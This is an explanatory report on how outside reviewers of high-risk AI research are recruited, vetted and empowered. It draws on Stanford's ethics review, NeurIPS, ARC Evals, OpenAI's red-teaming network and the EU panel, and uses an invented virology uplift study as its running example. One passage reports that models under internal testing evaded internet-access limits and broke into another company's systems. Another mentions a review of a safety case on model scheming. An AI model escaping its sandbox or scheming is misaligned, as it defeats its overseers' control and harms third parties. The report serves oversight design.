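# External review of high-risk AI research: standing reviewer pools and case-by-case recruitment

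## What an outside reviewer of a high-risk AI experiment does

In external review, someone outside the team and institution proposing a piece of AI research gives an opinion on it. This matters most for high-risk experiments, which could cause serious harm while they run or through the models, data or findings they produce. The review's organiser needs people who understand the experiment and have no stake in its outcome. The organiser can keep a group of vetted reviewers ready or look for reviewers once an application for funding, approval or access arrives.

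### An invented application

Suppose a university group asks a funder for money to fine-tune an open-weight language model on virology data. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and fine-tuning means training a finished model further on narrower material. The group then wants to give the fine-tuned model to volunteers with no laboratory background and measure how much better they do on virology tasks than volunteers who have only a search engine. The purpose is defensive, because governments and developers would want to know if a cheap modification gives novices real help.

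Most of the danger comes from what the project would leave behind. Someone could copy the modified model from a university server. The cleaned training data would save a malicious group the work of collecting and preparing its own. Even the result is sensitive if it reveals which recipe works, which makes it an information hazard, or true information whose spread could enable harm. Biologists and AI researchers call the wider problem dual use. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts developed without harmful intent.

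Other experiments cause harm while they are running. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how models that OpenAI was testing internally got around limits on internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Careful decisions about publication would not have prevented the break-in.

The funder wants the reviewer's opinion on the experiment's likely harm, safeguards, benefit and publication. To judge the likely harm, the reviewer compares what the experiment could make possible with what a determined novice can already get from the unmodified model and public papers. For the safeguards, the reviewer looks at where the group will store the model, who can access it, how the group will screen volunteers and what result would make the group stop. Judging the benefit includes asking whether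 a safer design, perhaps one using a harmless virus, would answer the same question. The reviewer also considers what the group should publish. The group could release the score but withhold the method, data and model, though each omission makes the score harder for others to check.

### Why the applicants' own judgement may not suffice

Applicants know their experiment better than any outsider will, but *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for bringing outsiders in. Developers may misrepresent what they know about their systems, and they may fail to find problems, sometimes because they have an incentive not to look. The paper is about AI companies, whereas a university group has no product to sell, so deceit is a smaller worry. But the group still has a grant and a publication at stake, and it can miss problems just as a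 company can.

Some survey evidence shows how researchers handle this alone. Kaffee and colleagues surveyed people who work on language technology between April and June 2022. Of the respondents, 77% called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% said they thought about it often or always. The largest group, 31.8%, took no steps to prevent misuse of their work. Only 48 of 256 participants completed the form, nearly all of them in Europe and North America, and the survey predates ChatGPT. It is therefore weak evidence of how common neglect is, but it does suggest that researchers who are concerned about misuse often don't make a habit of addressing it.

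Existing ethics review fills only part of this gap. According to the same paper, it concentrates on research's effects on individual subjects and gives less attention to wider social effects. An institutional review board, the committee that must approve covered research on human subjects before it begins, would look closely at the virology volunteers, but it could approve their consent forms without anyone asking what strangers might do with the model.

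### Standing pools, case-by-case recruitment and the choices around them

A standing pool is a group of reviewers whom an organiser has vetted and engaged in advance. The organiser calls on some or all of them for each case. If the members meet and decide together, the pool is a standing committee, and they usually serve fixed terms. In case-by-case recruitment, the organiser finds, vets and engages reviewers only after an application arrives.

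With a pool, the funder in the example could write at once to a virologist, a specialist in testing language models and a security engineer, all of whom had already signed confidentiality terms. Without one, it would have to identify these people, persuade them to take part, vet them and wait for signatures. Setting up a pool takes much of the same work, but it is done in advance, except for the check for conflicts of interest, which depends on who is applying.

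Many arrangements mix the two, with a small standing core that handles every application and adds specialists as the subject demands. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar arrangement for audits of the leading AI companies. A lead auditor would take responsibility for the whole audit and subcontract the parts that need expertise it lacks. They expect such gaps to be common in the near to medium term. On this model, the funder's regular reviewers would know AI testing and security, and a virologist would join them for this application.

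People often confuse four other decisions with the choice between a standing pool and case-by-case recruitment. One is the choice of selecting body, which picks the reviewers for a case and may be the applicant, a funder, a regulator or a trust. Reviewers whom applicants pick from a standing pool could easily be less independent than a stranger recruited by the funder for a single case.

Whoever arranges a review must also decide whether and how to pay the reviewer. Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's fee should never depend on the findings, but that this isn't enough, because an auditor may still expect future work to depend on pleasing the client. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, asks companies to cover its costs in some engagements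 and takes no money in others, and it discloses which in its public reports. Any of these arrangements could be used with a permanent panel or a reviewer recruited for a single case.

A reviewer's power also depends on how the funder handles the opinion. The funder could treat a negative review as advice or bind itself to refuse the grant, and it could publish the review, a summary, or nothing. A permanent committee whose advice the funder may ignore in private has less power than one temporary reviewer with a veto. Charnock and colleagues describe a similar range of options for evaluations inside AI companies: disclosure can range from nothing to a detailed report, and a serious concern can go to a senior employee, an oversight body such as the board, or a government.

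### Conflicts of interest, and why experts have them

A reviewer can have a conflict of interest without having done anything wrong. *Declaration of interests*, guidance from the UK public research funder UKRI, defines a conflict as a situation in which another role or relationship impairs or influences someone's judgement, could do so, or appears to do so. The US medical research agency NIH also includes circumstances that would make a reasonable person doubt a reviewer's impartiality.

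Financial conflicts of interest are the easiest to recognise. A virology reviewer might own equity in the company that released the open-weight model, and a finding that cheap modification makes it dangerous could hurt the share price. A reviewer whose laboratory tests models for that company has a less direct conflict, because they may not want to lose the next contract. UKRI counts both shares in a company named in an application and personal payments above £5,000 a year from the applicant's organisation as conflicts.

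NIH guidance on conflicts of interest also covers close personal friends of the reviewer, along with colleagues, mentors and students who have worked with the reviewer in the previous three years. In the example, this would cover a reviewer who wrote last year's paper on language models with the lead applicant. Rivalry can bias a reviewer against an application. A scientist building a competing test of AI virology skills might gain if the application failed, and an archived NIH page, *COI Information*, lists longstanding scientific or personal differences as a possible conflict.

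A public position on the question under review is the most awkward kind of conflict of interest. One candidate reviewer may have campaigned for a ban on open-weight models, and another may have argued in print that fears of AI-assisted bioweapons are overblown. Neither needs a financial stake to have a conflict. Stanford University's *APB Conflict of Interest Guidelines* (2024), written for its biosafety panel, could cover such positions under a category for other nonfinancial interests that a member believes would interfere with objective review. But almost everyone who knows the subject has a view on it, so picking reviewers with differing views seems more workable than searching for people with none.

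The remedies for a conflict of interest differ in strength. Disclosure means the reviewer tells the selecting body about the interest, and the body decides whether it matters. Recusal means the reviewer withdraws from the case. GAO's *NIH Conflict of Interest* (2007), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes it as not participating in work that would affect a personal interest or involve a personal relationship. Exclusion means the selecting body keeps the person out. UKRI uses all three. Assessors must declare their interests, panellists may have to leave the room, and staff do not invite anyone with a known conflict on that application. UKRI discards a reviewer's opinion if a conflict comes to light after it is submitted.

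Strictly excluding reviewers with ties to AI companies is difficult because few people are qualified. Learning to test powerful models takes computing power and access to systems that companies control, so many people acquire the skill as employees or contractors of those companies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that the ability to conduct rigorous external evaluations is concentrated in a handful of well-resourced organisations. Biosecurity expertise is even scarcer, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest that only a few government bodies may have it. Brundage and colleagues report that many experts on the most advanced AI also hold equity in the companies that build it, and warn that excluding all of them could leave too few qualified auditors.

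They compromise by separating roles. A lead auditor should own no direct equity in the company under audit, other team members should disclose what they hold, and recent employees can do narrow technical tasks. In the virology case, this would let a former employee of the model's developer check the fine-tuning set-up but not write the recommendation to the funder.

A standing pool can also create ties among its reviewers. *COI Information* treats members of a group that meets regularly as having a relationship with one another, and assigns a member's own proposal to a different group. In a field as small as AI virology, reviewers in the pool will sometimes be applicants themselves.

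### The ASPIRE checklist and later proposals

Anderljung and colleagues organise the conditions for useful external scrutiny under the acronym ASPIRE. The table applies their six requirements to the invented application.

| Requirement | What it means | In the virology application |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Reviewers can examine the model and information about its development, without creating leaks | The experimental plan, the list of training data and the security arrangements |
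| Searching attitude | Reviewers look for unknown problems as well as running standard tests | Asking, for instance, whether volunteers could keep copies of the model's answers |
| Proportionality | Scrutiny increases with risk | More scrutiny for data on dangerous human viruses than on plant viruses |
| Independence | The developer gives up some control over selection and pay, scope and methods, access, and what happens to the results | The funder chooses and pays the reviewers and receives their opinion directly |
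| Resources | Reviewers have enough time, money and computing power | Paid working days, and perhaps a trial on a smaller model |
| Expertise | The reviewers together cover the necessary fields | Virology, AI testing and information security |

The paper focuses on large commercial models, and some of its advice does not suit smaller projects. It recommends at least six months of outside scrutiny before a leading model is deployed, which could exceed the useful life of a small university project. Its advice that outside findings should inform the decision whether to train a model does apply to smaller projects, as does its suggestion to predict the model's abilities from similar, smaller models or from the training data. The virology reviewers could do both before the group fine-tunes anything. The paper also points out that whoever controls access has a veto in practice, so a funder that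 picks excellent reviewers does little to secure independence if the applicants decide which documents the reviewers see.

Later proposals have turned parts of this list into working rules. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, sets minimum conditions for access, resources, control over the analysis and openness about methods. SecureBio has published how it follows the standard. It accepts no funding that depends on results, and it controls the text of its own public reports. Companies may identify confidential business information for redaction, but they cannot remove unfavourable results. SecureBio itself withholds hazardous biological details and states whether the omissions materially affect its conclusions.

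Brundage and colleagues add four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how much an auditor verified and how much it took on trust. Charnock and colleagues call for greater access. They want outside evaluators, called embedded assessors, to work continuously inside an AI company with access like an employee's and to report publicly at least every quarter. In the first pilot, which was far smaller, one person from METR, an AI evaluation organisation, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents.

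In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) question whether taking part in an evaluation gives anyone authority over it. They studied twelve African evaluation projects and three international joint tests. In one joint test, Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data, but Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models. Evaluators who designed tests but did not control the computing, data, funding and model access behind them were at most partly independent. A virologist would be in a comparable position if the funder consulted them about the volunteers' tasks but never showed them the security plan.

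*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports little consensus on the protocols or scope of external assessments, or on how to disclose the results and act on them.

### Plans, papers, models and risk assessments

What a reviewer can accomplish depends heavily on when they receive the work. If the experiment is still being planned, the applicants can change any part of it or decide not to run it. But the reviewer has to predict the outcome, because there is no model to test and there are no results to read. In the virology case, only an objection at this stage could prevent the modified model from being created.

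A reviewer who sees a finished paper has better evidence than one who sees only a plan, but fewer choices. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), a study of ethics concerns that reviewers raise at AI conferences, proposes an earlier ethics submission because data collection and experiments may be complete by the time reviewers see the full paper. It also reports that often only one reviewer on a panel raises the concern, so a new panel may miss it when the researchers submit the paper elsewhere. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) proposes stricter rules for high-risk research on deceptive models, including registration and progress reports to an institutional body, but places external review at the pre-publication stage. Under equivalent rules, a virology project could have produced its model before any outsider examined the plan.

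Reviewers can test a trained model directly instead of guessing what it can do. SecureBio tests models shortly before release and asks for versions without safety filters, to learn what a model could do if someone defeated its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says such assessments can confirm a developer's claims, add independent methods and supply missing expertise. Because the developer has already trained the model, the remaining decision is usually whether and how to release it.

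A company's risk assessment is an argument about a model or about the company's own practices, and outside reviewers examine its reasoning. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes one such review. A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that the risk of harm is within an acceptable bound. Google DeepMind's addressed whether a model is capable of scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its users did not give it. The reviewers examined the public document using an established method for reviewing such arguments, with limited engagement from the company. Reviewers in that position can find gaps in the logic more easily than they can check the underlying experiments.

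## Ethics review of AI research at Stanford and NeurIPS

Ethics reviewers at Stanford University assess some AI projects at the planning stage, while those at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, assess finished papers. Both processes cover ordinary AI research and were not designed for experiments as dangerous as the virology project. Stanford has published an evaluation of its process.

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) began in 2020. Researchers who win certain grants from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) receive no money until they have completed the review. The founders wanted someone to consider harm to society at large, which institutional review boards are supposed to leave aside under US federal rules. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) write in *ESR* that they attached the review to funding because most AI research at Stanford never goes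 before an institutional review board, but researchers are often looking for money.

### From statement to grant

Applicants submit an ESR statement with their proposal. In the first part, they describe the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. In the second, they set out principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design applies them. The founders added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. Under this rule, the virology group would have to say where it would keep its model and who could open it, rather than just write that theft was improbable.

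HAI judges scientific merit first and forwards only the proposals it wants to fund, so the ESR panel spends no time on applications that would fail anyway. HAI also estimates the number and type of proposals in advance, which lets the ESR form its panel before they arrive.

Each proposal goes to at least two panellists. One represents its broad field, such as medicine or engineering, and the other brings a complementary perspective. Both score their concern from 1 to 5 and comment on the risks, the researchers' strategies for reducing them, and whether the research design includes those strategies. The panel then meets to discuss the proposals that caused the most concern. The chairs and panellists end the meeting by deciding which projects to recommend at once and which applicants must reply to the panel first.

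All applicants receive the written comments. When the panel wants a reply from an applicant, a chair passes that reply to the relevant panellists, collects their views and drafts a response. The exchange continues by email if the two sides are moving towards agreement and moves to a meeting if they are not. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, the panel's exchange with researchers takes one to two weeks.

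The ESR then sends HAI its recommendation, and HAI releases the funds. The panel may recommend against a grant, but Bernstein and colleagues describe this as a last resort, and HAI kept the final decision. The panel can influence whether HAI funds an experiment but cannot stop it, because researchers whom HAI turned down could still do the work with other funding.

In one published case, a team planned AI tutors that would learn to keep students engaged over the long term. Panellists worried that the system would concentrate on the students who were easiest to retain and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. They also asked whether the tutors would displace teachers and whose data the team would collect. The team promised to design for classrooms with a teacher present, test the system on diverse groups and consult experts in educational equity, and the panel approved the project.

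The panel was more lenient with a project on remote sensing, the analysis of images and other data collected from a distance. The applicants acknowledged that authoritarian states might use their models for surveillance, but argued that such states could already gather their own data. Panellists pointed out that this was an assumption and that naming a misuse does not prevent it, but they passed the project without asking the applicants for a reply.

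### Panellists and their colleagues

The first panels drew on nine departments: anthropology, communication, computer science, history, management science and engineering, medicine, philosophy, political science and sociology. By 2021–2022 the panel had seven faculty panellists and two staff panellists, with four faculty members as co-chairs. It is a standing committee, though its members divide most of the reading and discuss only the hardest cases together.

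The panel's expertise is broad but not focused on catastrophic misuse. Bernstein and colleagues list interests ranging from medical anthropology to robotics, but not biosecurity or computer security. For the virology application, panellists from medicine and philosophy could ask good questions about who might want the model, but they would have more trouble judging whether the cleaned training data would help someone make a dangerous virus.

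Panellists are outside the research team but review colleagues at their own university, so they are only partly external. To avoid damaging relations between colleagues, the ESR keeps the first comments anonymous and has the chairs handle all later contact. Anonymity makes it easier for panellists to be blunt, but it does not address friendship or rivalry, which NIH's conflict rules would cover. The anonymity may also be weak, because the 2021–2022 panel had only one historian and one sociologist, and the ESR's website named them both.

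### What the first year's evaluation found

Bernstein and colleagues evaluated the first year, in which the ESR reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. The panel asked for a reply from the applicants on all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals (39% of the total). Three of the seed proposals went through more than one round. The ESR eventually supported all 41, although at least one panellist wanted to veto several.

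The evaluators also sorted the issues raised on the 35 seed projects into themes. A second person repeated part of the sorting and agreed almost perfectly with the first. The researchers' column lists the number of issues in their own statements, and the panel's column lists the number of issues that the researchers had not identified.

| Issue | Raised by researchers | Added by panellists |
|---|---|---|
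| Unrepresentative data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for an institutional review board, such as consent | 14 | 6 |
| Involving affected people in design and use | 13 | 8 |
| Dual use | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society in general | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

Panellists raised new concerns on 26 of the 35 projects, including dual use on eight projects whose researchers had not mentioned it. These counts are the evaluation's best evidence that outside reviewers contribute something, because they come from documents rather than from what people remembered or chose to say. They don't measure how serious the missed risks were.

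The better-known results come from a survey of the seed projects' lead researchers, answered by 23 of the 35 projects. Of those who answered, 58% said the ESR had influenced their project's design. This figure is imprecise because there were so few responses. *Ethics and society review*, the version of the study in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%. Among researchers whom the panel had asked for a reply, 67% said the ESR had influenced their project's design.

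Interviewers from outside the ESR and HAI faculty then spoke to 16 researchers from 15 projects, who described more modest effects. Four named a change they had made, including one who had reoriented the project around privacy. Six expected the review to shape work that had barely started. Five did not think it had changed their design, and one said that the panel's points concerned data the team had already collected.

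Every survey respondent was willing to go through the ESR again, though 37% of those who had not had to reply to the panel would return only if a funder required it.

These answers have several limitations. The evaluators did not know what the researchers thought or did about ethics beforehand, and a few interviewees said they had applied partly because of the ESR, so the group may have been unusually sympathetic. The survey left out the six large projects, all of which had to reply to the panel. Everyone surveyed had also won the panel's support and might face it again in a later grant round, so they had a reason to answer politely.

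Even an honest answer could not show that the review reduced harm, because a researcher can change a design without making it safer, and the evaluation had no comparison group of similar projects that had skipped the review. The evaluation also did not follow the projects long enough to see whether researchers kept their promises, though Bernstein and colleagues were arranging for grantees to give an update in their annual reports.

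Consistency between reviewers is also uncertain. Bernstein and colleagues say the pilot suggests that different panellists would be similarly concerned about the same proposal, but they call for a proper study of whether reviewers would identify the same problems.

Some researchers wanted a firmer opinion from the ESR. A medical researcher complained that it did not help decide whether a project's benefits outweighed its risks, and an engineer could not tell how serious the panel thought its concerns were. The panellists had scored their level of concern, but the ESR does not share the scores with applicants. Withholding them seems a mistake for a high-risk experiment, because the applicants and the funder both need to know which objections are serious enough to stop the work.

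Researchers were also divided over giving the panel a veto. Most survey respondents favoured letting it reject especially problematic proposals, and several interviewees wanted it to do so only after researchers had been given a chance to revise. One medical researcher questioned how much authority a board should have if it suffers no consequences when a project it approved turns out badly. Some engineers feared that a veto would block research into the dangers that people most need to understand. The virology project, which had a defensive purpose, illustrates this concern.

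### Growth and change since the pilot

By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals, involving over 250 researchers and $67 million in funding, according to a letter to the US National Science Foundation from scholars at the ESR and Stanford HAI (2024). The Stanford Daily reports that it also received one-off requests to review proposed projects outside its original grant rounds and started expanding beyond HAI.

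Stanford HAI still applies the review to its grants. Its *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* lists the ESR's recommendations among the selection criteria. Proposals for the *2026 Seed Grants* are due on August 18, 2026, and undergo a scientific review and an ethics and society review. Awards will follow in November.

The process has become more like coaching. Applicants now get a template with common risks, questions and examples, which researchers in the first year had asked for. Misuse has remained one of the main concerns, and Stanford HAI counted it in 61% of the projects it funded. In the first year, researchers or panellists raised dual use on 18 of the 35 seed projects, or about half, though the "misuse" and "dual use" categories may not match exactly.

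One project came fairly close to a high-risk AI experiment. Its researchers wanted to build an algorithm that predicts how toxic new chemicals are, and they realised from the examples in the ESR template that someone could use it to find poisons. They promised to publicise the tool's proper uses and monitor how people used it. The panel thought this was not enough for a tool so attractive to malicious users. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and went back to the ESR, which began to develop a framework for misuse of AI in biomedicine. The panel could see that the proposed safeguards were weak even though it had no better ones ready. Because the panel is permanent, it can also apply what it learned to the next project of this kind.

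The same letter, written by people with years of experience running a standing panel, recommends a different approach for the National Science Foundation. It suggests adding one or two people to existing merit panels and recruiting ad hoc reviewers for projects with particular ethical needs, because this may take less time than setting up a separate process. Unlike Stanford, which has one campus and predictable grant rounds, a national funder receives proposals on almost any subject.

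### Papers that reach NeurIPS

In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, including possible harm. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes how the review worked that year. Technical reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns, and the organisers passed flagged papers with strong technical reviews to a pool of ethics advisers. Of the thirteen papers the advisers received, the conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the broader impact section or remove problematic datasets.

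Like Stanford, NeurIPS had a standing group of advisers and did not have to find someone new for each paper. But Stanford's panellists read every proposal that HAI wants to fund, while the NeurIPS advisers depended on technical reviewers to notice a problem first. That depends partly on chance, since the 2026 study of ethics concerns at AI conferences found that often only one reviewer on a paper raises them. This process also kept technically weak papers from reaching the advisers. Such a paper can still come with a hazardous dataset, and its authors can post both online after the conference rejects the paper.

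Impact statements do not remove the need for a good reviewer. Prunkl and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which British nanoscience researchers had to list the risks of their work when they applied for grants. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. Some later said they had felt unqualified for the task. The applicants who considered larger effects had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

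NeurIPS introduced a checklist for authors at its 2021 conference that covers research ethics, societal impact, reproducibility and transparency. *Atomist or holist?* reports that other conferences and journals were adopting the idea of expert ethics review, and that CVPR, a large computer vision conference, adapted the NeurIPS guidelines in 2022.

Conference reviewers cannot assume that an experiment has already had an ethics review. *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) used a language model to search conference papers for signs of earlier ethics review. Among NeurIPS papers from 2021 and 2022 that collected data from people, 53.6% reported an independent review. At AAAI, another AI conference, 9.9% did from 2021 to 2023. Some of the other studies may have had a review that the paper did not mention, but a conference reviewer has no way to tell.

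By the time a paper is submitted, it is too late to protect anyone from the experiment itself. Prunkl and colleagues describe a 2015 study of internet censorship that used the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without their knowledge or consent, to test which websites were accessible. The programme committee of SIGCOMM, a computer networking conference, debated the paper at length and published it with a statement about the ethical controversy. Rejecting it would not have helped those people, because any government that noticed their computers requesting banned sites would have done so months earlier.

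### A separate review for risky papers

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups, wanted AI conferences and journals to go further. Its *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) recommends that ordinary peer reviewers judge only how well authors have engaged with the consequences of their work. A separate, multidisciplinary group would decide what to do about papers that pose a significant risk but are otherwise good enough to accept. The group could ask authors to redact parts, release the work in stages or share the code only with people they have vetted.

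The main argument for separating the two jobs is that they need different expertise. Someone who can tell whether an algorithm works may know little about how criminals or hostile governments would use it. The Partnership also worries that if reviewers base their decision on the risks that authors admit to, authors will learn to admit to fewer. It therefore wants reviewers to reward a frank discussion of risk and to look beyond the authors' account when assessing the danger.

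That frank discussion can itself be an information hazard, because a careful list of misuses could guide someone planning one. The Partnership suggests that authors give reviewers the full version and redact it before publication. Confidentiality then becomes more important, because the reviewers would have the most dangerous part of the paper.

The Partnership presents this as a fallback. It would prefer research leaders to consider consequences when teams first form their ideas, so that publishers rarely have to withhold a paper. It also warns that researchers will resent reviews that are too slow for the field.

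Finding reviewers is difficult. The Partnership says that AI peer review is already overstretched, that researchers have more incentive to write papers than to review them, and that many researchers do not feel confident judging consequences. It proposes a database of AI researchers, ethicists and experts from other fields, which research teams could also consult before they start.

A database of this kind would save an organiser from searching for names, but not from the rest of the work of setting up a standing pool. Pay would also be a problem, because reviewers usually work for free as part of their jobs, but the Partnership notes that some of the people needed for a diverse pool may have no institution to support them.

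## Standing groups of experts for frontier AI

ARC Evals, the evaluation group that became METR and now reviews AI companies' work, appointed a committee to advise on its own most dangerous experiments. The committee is closer to the virology example than anything at Stanford or NeurIPS, because it existed specifically for research that could end in catastrophe. Other standing groups for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) mostly deal with models rather than research plans. OpenAI recruited a network of experts to test its models, and the European Union has a panel of 60 experts to help enforce its AI law. California will keep a public register of AI auditors rather than a panel.

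### The ARC Evals oversight committee

ARC Evals developed tests for dangerous capabilities in language models to give early warning of them. In *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee*, it acknowledged that this work was itself risky, because the experiments could do harm without proper supervision and publishing the methods in full could help others develop harmful capabilities. The virology project poses the same two risks.

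ARC Evals kept primary responsibility for its own conduct. Its standard was to impose risks on society only if they were small compared with those imposed by AI developers and the benefits were commensurate. This comparison is a weak point because it lets an evaluator take larger risks as developers become more reckless.

The committee's task was to advise on the decisions and activities that could do the most damage, and to hold ARC Evals to account. Its members could not legally bind the organisation, but they could criticise its decisions in public, whereas Stanford's panellists take their objections to the applicants and the funder. This power might have mattered even if nobody used it, because a public rebuke from its own advisers would embarrass an organisation that exists to warn others about dangerous AI.

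It would have been awkward to use, though, because a member who objected to an experiment would have had to explain why without revealing a method that might be an information hazard. The member would also have needed to hear about the experiment before it started.

It is unclear from public sources who the committee's members were, what advice they gave or whether the committee still exists. An old home page from the Alignment Research Center, which housed ARC Evals, names Beth Barnes as the project's leader and Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky as advisers, but the advisers may not have sat on the committee. There is no readily available record of the committee's closure or of any public criticism. The members may have had no complaints, settled disagreements privately or rarely heard from ARC Evals. The case is good evidence that an evaluator saw a need for oversight of its own experiments,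 but it does not show whether the oversight worked.

### How appointing a board can fail

In 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, whose members included Kay Coles James, the president of a right-wing think tank, and Dyan Gibbens, the chief executive of a drone company. The appointments met strong resistance, and Google shut the council down a week after announcing it, before it could give any advice. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier count it among several failures that show how difficult these bodies are to design.

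The council's short life suggests that balancing reviewers with opposing views is harder when their names are public. In a single confidential review, a funder can pair a sceptic with an enthusiast and few people will notice. If a company appoints the same two people to a public council, people may take each appointment as a sign of what the company values, and objections to one or two members can lead to the whole council being closed. Case-by-case recruitment attracts less attention, but the privacy also makes it easier to pick a sympathetic reviewer.

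An ethics board can fail even after years of operation. Axon, which makes Tasers, had had a board on AI and policing for three years when nine of its eleven members resigned in June 2022. Axon had announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Resigning together is a way to criticize a company publicly, but members can do it only once, and the company loses the people who objected. Later that year, Axon announced a new council that gives feedback on a limited number of products.

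Schuett and colleagues define an ethics board as a collective body intended to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. One job they propose for it is overseeing publications and model releases. The board could review the risks itself, check someone else's review or commission an external one. It would work rather like an institutional review board, but with concerns beyond protecting human subjects. If the virology group worked at a company with such a board, the board could notice the danger in the plan and then recruit a virologist for that one case.

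The same paper warns that other teams might assess risks less thoroughly if they relied on the board to catch problems. This would be worst if the board had time only for a quick check. A part-time board might review a company's risk management badly, because the work takes many hours and expertise that most board members lack.

Companies also differ in how much power they give these bodies. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, while Microsoft's AI ethics committee advises the company's leaders. Schuett and colleagues reason from examples like these and do not measure results, so their paper is more useful as a list of design options than as evidence that any one of them reduces risk.

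### OpenAI's Red Teaming Network

OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, announced in 2023, was a pool of individual experts who made no collective decisions. Red teaming means probing a system for risks and weaknesses, often by trying to make it misbehave. OpenAI had already worked with outsiders on particular models, including GPT-4 and the image generator DALL·E 2. It created the network to move beyond one-off engagements, in which it selected experts shortly before a major release. It hoped for more varied and continuous advice, and planned to consult members at several stages of a model's development.

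Experts applied through an open call that listed 26 fields, from biology and cybersecurity to law and child safety. OpenAI looked for people with demonstrated expertise in a relevant field, enthusiasm for AI safety and no conflicts of interest, and it wanted a range of backgrounds, countries and languages. Applicants did not need technical ability or experience with AI, so OpenAI could take on a virologist who had never used a language model. That person would need help from someone who knew how to draw out a model's abilities. The announcement did not define a conflict of interest. OpenAI also chose and paid the members, so although they brought outside expertise, they did not have much independence from the company.

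Members were paid for their time on red-teaming projects, which could be as little as five hours a year. Paying them avoids the problem with unpaid reviewers that the Partnership on AI raised.

Network members worked under non-disclosure agreements, and some projects could stay confidential indefinitely, though members could still publish their own research. OpenAI pointed out that it had published many earlier findings in blog posts and in system cards, which describe how it tested a model and what it found, but the company still controlled what the public learned. Unlike members of the ARC Evals committee, who could have gone public with a serious worry, a network member might have broken a contract by doing so.

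OpenAI chose which members to call on for each project. It told members not to expect to test every new model and planned to emphasise new perspectives from one campaign to the next. Rotation brings in fresh ideas and makes it harder for a few testers to become too comfortable with the company, but the people testing a new model may not know what went wrong with the last one, or may apply a different standard. Members could discuss general practices and findings with one another between campaigns, which might have preserved some of that knowledge. OpenAI described the network as a complement to third-party audits, and its announcement gave members no say in whether to release a model.

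It is unclear whether OpenAI still calls on the people it selected for the network. Applications closed on December 1, 2023. An early version of the announcement said that OpenAI might reopen them in the near future. A later version omitted this and still gave the 2023 closing date in November 2026. OpenAI does not seem to have announced a second round or the network's end. The company did continue to work on red teaming. *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) introduced two OpenAI papers on external and automated red teaming. OpenAI has also made agreements with four outside assessors.

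### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union has written much more detailed rules for its experts. Its AI Act provides for a scientific panel to support the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. The Commission filled all 60 places in the first round. Suitable applicants who are not appointed go on a reserve list, which the Commission can use to replace a member it dismisses.

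The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required candidates to have a doctorate or equivalent experience, a record of research on AI or its effects, and expertise in at least one of eight areas. These areas include cyberattacks, the security of model weights, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The call also mentions human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, as the virology project would. This expertise is much closer to what the virology funder needs than the mix of disciplines on Stanford's panel.

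The panel must also have between one and three nationals of each EU country and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, if there are suitable applicants. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries. Of the 60 members on the European Commission's list, 11 come from elsewhere, one short of the maximum. The quotas probably help governments to trust the panel, but they could also force the Commission to turn down a well-qualified German specialist because the panel already has three Germans.

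During their term, members may not work for or have a contract with a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The call required the same of candidates when they applied. Members must also declare any interest that could compromise their independence or reasonably appear to, including relevant circumstances of close relatives. On the declaration form, they list jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts and research funding from the previous five years, along with current investments. The Commission publishes the declarations, and members must update them when their circumstances change.

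These rules keep out people with current jobs or contracts at AI companies, but someone who left such a company a month before applying could join. That seems a reasonable compromise, given the shortage of experts without such ties. The explicit ban does not mention shares. Members declare them, and the panel's secretariat has to manage them as a possible conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues' rule on lead auditors' equity is stricter.

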